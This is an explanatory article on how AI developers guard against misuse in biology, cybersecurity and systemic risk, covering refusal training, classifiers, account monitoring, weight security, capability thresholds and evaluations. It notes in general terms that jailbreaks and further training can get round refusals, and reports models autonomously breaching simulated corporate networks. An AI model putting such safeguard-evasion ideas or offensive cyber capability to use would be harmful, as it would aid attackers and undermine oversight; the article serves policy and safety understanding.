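# Safeguards for high-risk AI capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and systemic risk

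## What these safeguards are and why three domains are singled out

Safeguards for high-risk AI capabilities are measures that lower the chance or scale of serious harm from something an AI model can do. These models are large general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Much of the knowledge in them is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same knowledge can help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to spread a disease, and a network's defender or its attacker. A safeguard is meant to stop the harmful uses while keeping any disruption to legitimate ones tolerable. Industry documents often call safeguards "mitigations", as in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers'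 trade body.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or it can concede that the model may have the ability and show that something prevents the harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a late summer 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, draws this distinction. A safeguard can therefore be defined as whatever a developer's case relies on once the developer stops claiming that the model lacks the ability.

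The two arguments need different evidence. Tests of the model are enough to support a claim that it is unable to cause harm, and that claim still holds if someone steals the model. A claim that safeguards prevent harm needs tests by people trying to get around the safeguards, and some assurance that the developer keeps them switched on. It also fails if the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) get out, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls.

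Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers argued that their models were not capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be "sufficiently far below" its capability threshold for weapons, the level of dangerous ability at which it requires those safeguards. It could no longer say this of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out, so it activated the stronger protections as a precaution. It still argued that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, did not need them.

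OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product the company had classified as "high" capability for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would act as though it could. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August. On August 1, Google reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and that it had added protections while it studied whether the model had reached the threshold itself. Later that month, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that Grok 4, which had been on the market since July, also needed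 safeguards.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped short of calling their models dangerous, but when they could not tell whether a model had crossed the danger threshold, they began to act as if it had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for this in *Risky Business*. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is more critical. It argues that the companies had never properly shown that their previous generation of models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that their new claims varied a great deal in quality. According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI published a reasonable plan with decent evidence, Google disclosed almost nothing about how its protections worked, and xAI's assertions were doubtful.

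The complaint about disclosure is partly justified. Outsiders with access to a model can test what it will answer, but nobody outside the company can check how well it guards the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, still found wide differences in how much developers share about their safeguards. It has also become harder to argue that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August by the research group FAR.AI, described models as starting to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds, with outside evaluators confirming strong abilities in both biology and cybersecurity.

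The mid-2025 change concerned biology. In the model card that introduced the biological protections, Google reported that Deep Think had also triggered the early warning for cybersecurity but had not reached the company's thresholds there.

### The layers, in the order of a model's life

Two surveys classify the measures now in use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Safe AI Forum, identifies five practices on three levels. Filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards act on the model, monitoring and access control act on its deployment, and evaluation before release belongs to governance. The Frontier Model Forum's classification is similar but adds help for defenders outside the company. Neither includes the company's own security, but a case built on safeguards fails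 if the weights leak, so protecting the weights has to count as a layer. Evaluation is better treated as measurement, because it shows a developer which safeguards it needs but does not by itself make anyone safer. Monitoring is better split in two, because checking each exchange as it happens and watching an account over time are different jobs. That makes six layers: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking single exchanges, monitoring accounts, controlling access and protecting the weights.

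Before training a model, a developer can use an automated program to filter out, for example, documents about weapons development from the training data. In principle this is the most fundamental protection because it acts on the ability itself. If the filter were perfect, the developer could again argue that the model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm. But the Frontier Model Forum explains that a model also learns to help with vaccines from data about pathogens, and removing all such data would make the model far less useful for medicine. A model may also piece together a dangerous ability from harmless parts, or get the missing knowledge later from a document that a user supplies. The Forum's members therefore rely more on later safeguards.

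The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. In the simplest form, developers train the model on many examples of dangerous requests followed by polite refusals. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and to answer dual-use biology questions only in general terms, without actionable detail. Refusal training doesn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge, so a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, can sometimes extract it. Modest further training can also undo the refusals altogether. Too much refusal training makes a model refuse ordinary medical questions.

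Because of this weakness, developers surround the model with classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers and block or flag dangerous ones. OpenAI used two in sequence for ChatGPT agent. A fast one checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower and more capable one determines which category of threat the answer falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. Anthropic's classifiers are deliberately narrow. They are meant to stop users from extracting the long chains of detailed help that building such a weapon would take, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Some legitimate questions still get blocked, and how many depends on how strict the developer makes the classifiers.

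Account monitoring tracks a user's behavior over time, whereas a classifier assesses a single exchange. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford gives the example of a user whose requests are repeatedly blocked, who is flagged and then perhaps warned, given reduced access or banned. Monitoring may come too late to stop a particular answer, but that matters less in biology. OpenAI's threat analysis, done with outside biosecurity experts, concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months, which leaves time to catch them. This argument depends on that estimate, and a more capable model could shorten the time needed.

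Access control determines who may use which version of a model. Its most important form is trusted access, in which the developer applies fewer restrictions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, a vaccine researcher applies to Anthropic through an institution. Anthropic checks that the institution is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules before, then lifts some of the classifiers for that researcher. OpenAI planned a similar programme that would give vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use biology but still block weaponization for everyone.

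Finally, developers need to protect a model's weights from the moment training produces them. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights of a large model take up so much storage that stealing them under this limit would be slow, which gives defenders time to notice.

Developers stack these layers hoping that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. But the layers are not independent, because classifiers, monitoring and access control all run on the developer's computers, and all three are lost when someone else runs the model. This is usually the case with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

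Not every model supports every layer. Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences and produce more sequences, without conversing with a user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such a model has no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse. Refusal training therefore can't be applied to these models, and the review treats access control as the most important layer.

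### Why biology and cybersecurity keep coming up

Developers publish their thresholds, and the safeguards each one triggers, in documents called safety frameworks. Almost all of these frameworks cover biology and cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' measures mainly address CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Google's framework covers CBRN, cybersecurity, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on Gemini 3 Pro explains that the company's early research suggested these were the most likely sources of severe harm.

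Many technologies can do great harm. Biology and cybersecurity are singled out because skilled people have also been a bottleneck in both, and language models supply skill. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model than with the other resources available. Anthropic, after consulting biosecurity specialists, described the route to a CBRN weapon as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure. A model that answers repeated questions at any hour might help with each of these difficulties. Cyberattacks fit the pattern even better, because the model can do much of the work itself.

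Within CBRN, biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic's classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology centres on self-replicating biological agents. These can multiply and infect new victims long after the attacker has stopped, whereas a chemical may linger and keep poisoning people but does not increase in quantity.

A serious objection to the emphasis on knowledge is that a model might raise someone's score on a test of laboratory knowledge without bringing that person much closer to a weapon. Google itself concedes that producing such a weapon in the real world is hard, often fails, and requires restricted tools and materials that no chatbot provides. This is a good reason to measure uplift carefully, but a weaker reason to do without safeguards, because wrongly leaving them out would do far more harm than adding them unnecessarily.

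### Two meanings of "systemic"

Systemic risk, the third domain, is singled out mainly because it is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, which defines it as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The name causes confusion because the category includes biological and cyber risk. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, requires providers to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. European regulators would therefore consider a classifier that blocks help with a pathogen a safeguard against systemic risk.

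Economists use "systemic" differently, to describe a failure that spreads from one bank to others that depend on it. AI could cause something similar. If hundreds of lenders used the same model to assess borrowers, a faulty update could make all their assessments wrong in the same direction at once. "Spreading failure" is a clearer name for this, and using it reserves "systemic risk" for the EU's category.

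Company frameworks offer much less protection against spreading failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Structural risks are the closest to spreading failure, but the paper's technical approaches concentrate on misuse and misalignment. This focus is understandable, because refusal training and classifiers target bad requests, and there are none in the example of the lenders, where every user is honest and every question is ordinary. The two meanings overlap when an attack on one widely used piece of software brings down everyone who relies on it.

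### Four questions that separate the domains

The same six layers are available in every domain, so the choice among them has to depend on the nature of the harm, starting with who could cause it. In biology, OpenAI considered two kinds of attacker: novices trying to obtain and use a known threat, and experts whom a model might make more effective. A safeguard that stops an impatient novice may do little against a trained, well-funded team. In cybersecurity, the capable attackers are already active, and FAR.AI notes that states have used AI models in offensive operations. Systemic risk differs from both because failures can spread without an attacker.

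Blocking a type of request does more harm when a larger share of similar requests is legitimate. OpenAI found that some biological requests, such as those for help in evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders, hardly ever have an innocent purpose, and it blocks them for everyone. Detailed help with modifying a virus could serve medicine, so OpenAI reserves it for vetted users. Few cybersecurity requests can be sorted this clearly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders find weaknesses by attacking their own systems, so a model that will not attack is of limited use to them.

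Developers can rely more on detection and repair when the harm can be undone. After a cyberattack, a company can patch its software and restore its files from a backup, though it cannot make stolen data secret again. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is released. When the damage is permanent, a safeguard that detects misuse a day late may have failed completely, so developers have to rely more on the early layers of safeguards.

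People other than the developer could also stop the harm. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain that can be broken at several stages, of which access to the AI model is only one. An attacker in biology must at some point obtain physical material, and a firm that sells synthetic DNA can screen the order. Monitoring wastewater may reveal an outbreak early. Cyberattacks have no comparable step where a supplier can screen the attacker, so the main outside defence is to find and fix the flaws first. Unlike safeguards that a developer builds into its own product, these measures work whichever model the attacker used. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that people turned away by one model could look for another that will help them.

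## Setting a capability threshold

Setting a capability threshold means deciding which harm to prevent, whom the model might help, what to compare that help with, how to word the level, and what must happen when a model reaches it. Developers mostly decide these things themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to define thresholds but leaves the content to them. The EU's code of practice is a little stricter. Its signatories must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached, so that they always have a next level to watch for.

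### Four things to measure

The easiest quantity to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training ends and without running any tests. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26, so a model can fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. But compute is only loosely related to danger. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A specialised model trained only on protein sequences may need far less compute than a chatbot and still be dangerous in its narrow field. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

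A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among its member companies and outside biosafety experts. It describes capability thresholds as the most common kind in biology and as a compromise, because capability is a better guide to danger than compute and is easier to measure than risk. Instructions alone do not supply a laboratory or materials, so the Forum treats crossing a capability threshold mainly as a reason to assess the risk further or add safeguards, and advises developers to use other kinds of threshold as well.

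A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, for example by capping the expected loss per year. It measures what people care about, and it would let a regulator compare biological and cyber dangers in the same unit. The Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risks are so uncertain.

The last kind of threshold is a set amount of harm. California law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian law and the European code, uses nearly the same figures. Such a threshold is clear, but nobody can test a model against it directly. It also depends on how one counts incidents. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that each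 did $10 million of damage would do $10 billion in total, but none would come near the limit.

The Forum's list includes an outcome-based threshold as an alternative to a single number. The developer describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and assesses how much the model would contribute to it. Meta's framework uses this method. It ties a model's abilities to a concrete harm, but realistic and complete scenarios are difficult to write.

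A sensible scheme combines several of these measures. It uses compute to select which models to examine, and the size of harm to define what it is trying to prevent. An estimate of risk suggests how much help towards that harm is too much, and the capability threshold expresses that limit in terms testers can check. The EU code already allows this combination, since developers may add risk estimates to the levels they define by capability.

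### Which harm, and in whose hands

Developers and legislators have set thresholds at very different levels of harm. California's is 50 people, while the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns events comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions, or worse. A model could therefore help cause a catastrophe as California defines it without being any help in causing one on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic handles the legal definitions in separate documents, so what "catastrophic" means depends on which document uses it.

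The choice of harm also determines which weapons the developer studies. In 2025 Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI still has a single category for all four but builds its safeguards mainly against the same two. It explains that a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Focusing on chemical and biological weapons is reasonable if a government does the classified work.

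The next choice is which kind of user the threshold covers. There are many more novices than experts, but an expert with help could do something worse. Most developers therefore have a lower threshold for novices who make known weapons and a higher one for experts who make new ones. Developers can define a novice differently, so their thresholds may be closer than the labels suggest. In the Forum's comparison from May 2025, Microsoft placed a low-skilled person making a known weapon at its top level, "Critical", while OpenAI placed a "novice" doing the same at the lower level, "High". But OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in the subject, much like the medium-skilled person with a science education whom Microsoft also placed at "High".

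Until 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It now concerns help to a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of only a few hundred in the world. This definition is easier to test, because testers can ask a panel of specialists whether the model's work could replace theirs. Assessing what a state programme would gain is much harder from outside the state.

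Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. It calls these sets critical capability levels. The wording of its level for CBRN weapons has changed considerably. In the version the Forum reproduced, the model had to "significantly assist" a poorly resourced actor and substantially raise that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0, which METR quotes, includes actors with medium resources and refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. This change moves the level some way from a capability threshold towards a risk threshold, so Google DeepMind now has to estimate expected harm, which is difficult.

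The table compares the main definitions. OpenAI's entries follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where "tier 2" corresponds to the level the company calls "High" elsewhere. Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the newest on December 2.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
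|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, biosafety | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, make or use a biological threat | Other available resources |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and use a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
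| OpenAI, "High" for biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "High" for cyber | Small organisations | Scale up attacks by automating them, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN level 1, as quoted by METR | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

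### What to compare the model with

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. OpenAI's baseline for biology is 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the best models of 2023. The same new model will therefore look more dangerous under OpenAI's rule than under Anthropic's, even if both companies get identical results on the same tests.

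Other developers, including Amazon and Meta as of May 2025, have compared their models with whatever is available at the time. This allows danger to build up unnoticed, although it sounds more realistic than comparing with a year long past. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model raises attackers' success rate by 30% over the model before it. After four models, the rate is nearly three times what it was without AI. But if the threshold is a doubling relative to existing tools, and those include the previous model, none of the four crosses it. The Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost" and recommends a fixed year as one way to prevent it.

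A baseline fixed at 2021 becomes artificial as time passes, because testers can no longer easily find out what people would manage with that year's tools. And if a freely available model already gives the same help, a company may achieve little by restricting its own. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open. A developer could reasonably use both, a fixed one to see whether the danger has grown and a current one to see how much its own safeguards could reduce it. In a similar provision of its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total because of competitors' models.

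The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds no longer specifies a baseline. The version that the Forum reproduced in 2025 compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. The current definition requires only that the model can "significantly help". Anthropic may still use the old comparison in its tests, but it no longer has to under the definition.

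### How to word the level

Every biosafety threshold in the Forum's comparison depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which none of the companies defined. The Forum admits that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much, and that this makes companies hard to compare. If a model raises novices' success in a laboratory exercise from 20% to 30%, one developer can call the difference meaningful and another can call it minor without either breaking its own rule.

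Examples help a little. OpenAI says that a model on its "High" level for biology would give information similar to that from talking directly to an expert, and would let a non-specialist solve laboratory problems. A tester can at least compare the model with an expert on these points. Anthropic's definition for novel weapons is more precise because footnotes explain what it means by a well-resourced team, a small number of specialists and catastrophic harm.

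Another solution is to define the threshold with a number, such as a benchmark score. METR says that xAI and the coding company Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on benchmark scores when they assess their models. It is easy to check whether a model has scored above 50% on a test, but the test may not measure the capability that matters. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions about virology without being able to guide anyone through an experiment. People can still disagree about the wording of a numerical threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI that automates AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. The company revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says it has been difficult to apply.

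Whether a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber can depend on one verb. Under the formal definition, a model qualifies if it removes bottlenecks by "automating" attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this vague and raises the good objection that a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it automates their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) instead defines a "High" model as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws the defenders do not yet know about, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. This wording meets the objection because a model that only assists can now qualify, but it brings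 back the word "meaningfully".

Some harms do not fit this wording. OpenAI has not worked out levels for harmful manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release will do more against it than testing beforehand. A rule about whom a model helps also does not cover spreading failure, where there may be no attacker to help. Anthropic's policy suggests a way around this. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets, so a model can cross the threshold because people use it differently, without becoming more capable.

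### What crossing the line sets off

A capability threshold that doesn't specify a response only describes a capability. Among the frameworks METR compared, the one from G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, came close to doing this. G42 wrote that an AI able to facilitate biological threats would require "strict, proactive measures", which is too vague to establish what the company would do.

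OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about timing. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cyber, "Critical" means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described this bar as extremely high. Less than sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra, which came close enough to the "Critical" level that the company could not rule out that it had reached it.

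OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then tightened the isolation of its test environments and the protection of Astra's weights. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and it began to monitor for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, including during training. Without a rule that applied before release, OpenAI could have postponed these steps until launch. The framework set when safeguards were due but left much of their content to the company. The same critical post says that OpenAI never made clear how much assurance would be enough.

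Anthropic pairs each threshold with two responses, one it plans to carry out itself and a more demanding one it recommends for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep its existing classifiers, vetted access and security controls at least as strong as they are now, and expects this to meet the industry standard. For novel weapons, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to less than it recommends. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights, which would probably mean the fourth of five levels on a security scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its present protections to more kinds of request and to share policy proposals on early detection with governments.

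*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes misuse of models that run on the developer's own computers as a relatively low-stakes problem, because small cases will probably come to light before large ones and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is a plausible reason to delay the response for much of cybercrime, but with a contagious pathogen the first successful case may be a large one.

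### RAND's if-then scheme

All these thresholds belong to companies with large general-purpose models. Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, often come from universities or small firms that have no safety framework. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a RAND report that Allison Berke, Jeffrey Lee and colleagues published in December, proposes a scheme for these tools. It starts from the premise that no mechanism currently ties guardrails to specific advances in the tools, and that existing rules cannot keep up with new hazards in near real time.

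The scheme consists of "if-then" pairs. The "if" is a particular hazardous capability of a tool and a risk threshold for it. The "then" is a policy response, which can include preparations that officials make before the capability arrives. In a hypothetical pair, if a protein-design tool can reliably produce harmful proteins that the screening of DNA orders fails to recognise, then DNA suppliers update their screening within a month and the tool's developer limits access to vetted laboratories. Unlike an AI company's own framework, a public scheme could assign tasks to businesses that have never trained an AI model, such as the DNA suppliers in this example.

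The trigger for action can also be something that comes before the capability. In 2025, the US National Academies recommended that the government watch for new biological datasets, because a tool cannot learn a skill without suitable data. Officials would start looking for a capability once someone had collected the data that makes it possible. This gives them more time but causes many false alarms, since most biological data serves harmless research.

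RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for if-then frameworks among the specialists in its workshops, who wanted specific, measurable signs of danger rather than broad hypothetical scenarios. The main attraction of these frameworks is that people agree on the response before anyone has a product to defend. They still need someone to test the tools and someone with the authority to act on the results. They also cover only capabilities that their designers have thought of. Once a university has put a tool online for anyone to download, limiting access to it achieves little.

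### An example in invented numbers

One way to decide how much help from a model is too much is to calculate the expected harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that people attempt a certain kind of attack twenty times a year, that 0.1% of attempts succeed without a model and 0.3% with one, and that each success does $10 billion of harm.

Without the model, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years, and the expected harm is $200 million a year. With the model, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 a year, or about one every seventeen years, and the expected harm is $600 million a year. The model therefore adds $400 million of expected harm a year. If society will tolerate an increase of $100 million, safeguards must prevent the other $300 million, or three quarters of the increase.

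A classifier that blocks three quarters of dangerous requests would not necessarily reduce harm by three quarters, because attackers can try again after a refusal.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Harm the model adds per year | Share that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 75% |
| Success rate with the model is only 0.2% | $200 million | 50% |
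| The model also tempts more people to try, so attempts rise from 20 to 30 | $700 million | 86% |
| Each success does $50 billion of harm | $2 billion | 95% |

Working backwards through the same arithmetic gives a capability threshold. With twenty attempts and $10 billion of harm per success, an extra $100 million of expected harm corresponds to a rise in the success rate of 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. A model that helps less than this stays within the tolerance without any safeguards. "Significant" uplift can therefore be defined as anything that makes an attacker more than one and a half times as likely to succeed. Because testers cannot measure success in real attacks, they can look for an improvement of about that size on tasks that stand in for the difficult stages.

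The tolerance itself cannot be calculated. Someone has to decide that the model's benefits, in medicine and elsewhere, justify $100 million a year in expected harm, and most of the people who would bear that harm are not the developer's customers. An average also hides how losses are spread over time. Most years have no loss, but one year has a loss of $10 billion, which many people would consider worse than a steady $600 million a year.

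### Whether anyone can estimate such risks

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a biological attack as a chain in which a malicious intention has to become an idea, then biological data, then a living agent that someone must grow and test. Estimating the whole chain requires estimating each stage, and the errors multiply. If four stages are each uncertain by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction, and there are too few real attacks to check it against.

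An uncertain number can also be worse than no number, because it looks objective. In the example above, a developer that wanted to release its model without safeguards would only have to assume five attempts a year instead of twenty. The added harm would then fall to $100 million, which is exactly the tolerance, and no outsider could prove the assumption wrong.

These are strong reasons against letting a risk estimate decide a release by itself, but weaker reasons against using one to set a capability threshold, because a threshold does not need a precise estimate. Suppose the true number of attempts could be anywhere between 2 and 200 a year, with the other invented figures unchanged. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 2% adds $380 million of expected harm even with two attempts, so it needs safeguards whatever the true number is. A model that raises the rate by 0.001 percentage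 points adds only $20 million even with 200 attempts, so it needs none. Not knowing the number of attempts affects the decision only for models between these two.

Writing down even a poor estimate also makes disagreements more specific. Two people who disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful" have little to discuss, but if one assumes five attempts a year and the other twenty, they can look for evidence about the number of attempts. A regulator can ask the developer to justify its figure or use the more cautious one.

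For models in the middle range, the estimate doesn't settle the decision, so the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI builds in safety margins and has treated doubtful models, such as ChatGPT agent, as over the threshold. Under this rule, the developer and its legitimate users may have to live with safeguards that later prove unnecessary, but the developer also has a reason to pay for better tests.

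## Finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold

Evidence about a dangerous ability ranges from sets of exam questions, which are the cheapest source, to real attacks, which are the most informative. Tasks that the model carries out by itself, probing by experts, and controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't fall between the two. Developers can run the exam questions on every new model, but the questions measure what a model knows, whereas most thresholds concern what a person could do with its help.

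### Question sets

The best-known question set in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the questions require images, and the set leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that could be useful for misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

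Human experts get about 21% or 22% of the questions right, depending on whether questions with images are included. The best models now score nearly three times as high. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% with its biological classifiers switched off. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to solve through shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain the score.

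Experts score low on the Virology Capabilities Test because the questions are very hard, and tripling their score does not show that a model could run a laboratory. Question sets are more useful for ruling out a danger. A model that knows little virology cannot guide anyone through difficult virology, so a low score is good evidence that it is below the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to get its best answers. A high score is only a reason to run more expensive tests. The leading models now all score high, so the test can no longer provide evidence that any of them is below the threshold.

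A model may also have seen the answers during training. OpenAI tries to avoid this with Bio-Probe, one of several newer biology tests described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The model can't have memorised these results, but there are only 21 of them. If each estimate were scored as simply right or wrong, a model guessing at random would get at least two thirds right about 9% of the time.

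### Tasks that the model carries out itself

Testers can learn more by giving the model tools and a goal and checking the outcome. This works best in cybersecurity, because a test network can closely resemble a real one. The early tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on these exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

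Those figures are now out of date. ExploitBench, a harder test, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, although the test was designed to measure only the use of known ones.

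The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's design went through a security review. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every run they completed.

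GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article lists good reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes on one network are also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others. Even so, moving from a weakly defended network to a reviewed one in under eight months is a large change. The UK's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

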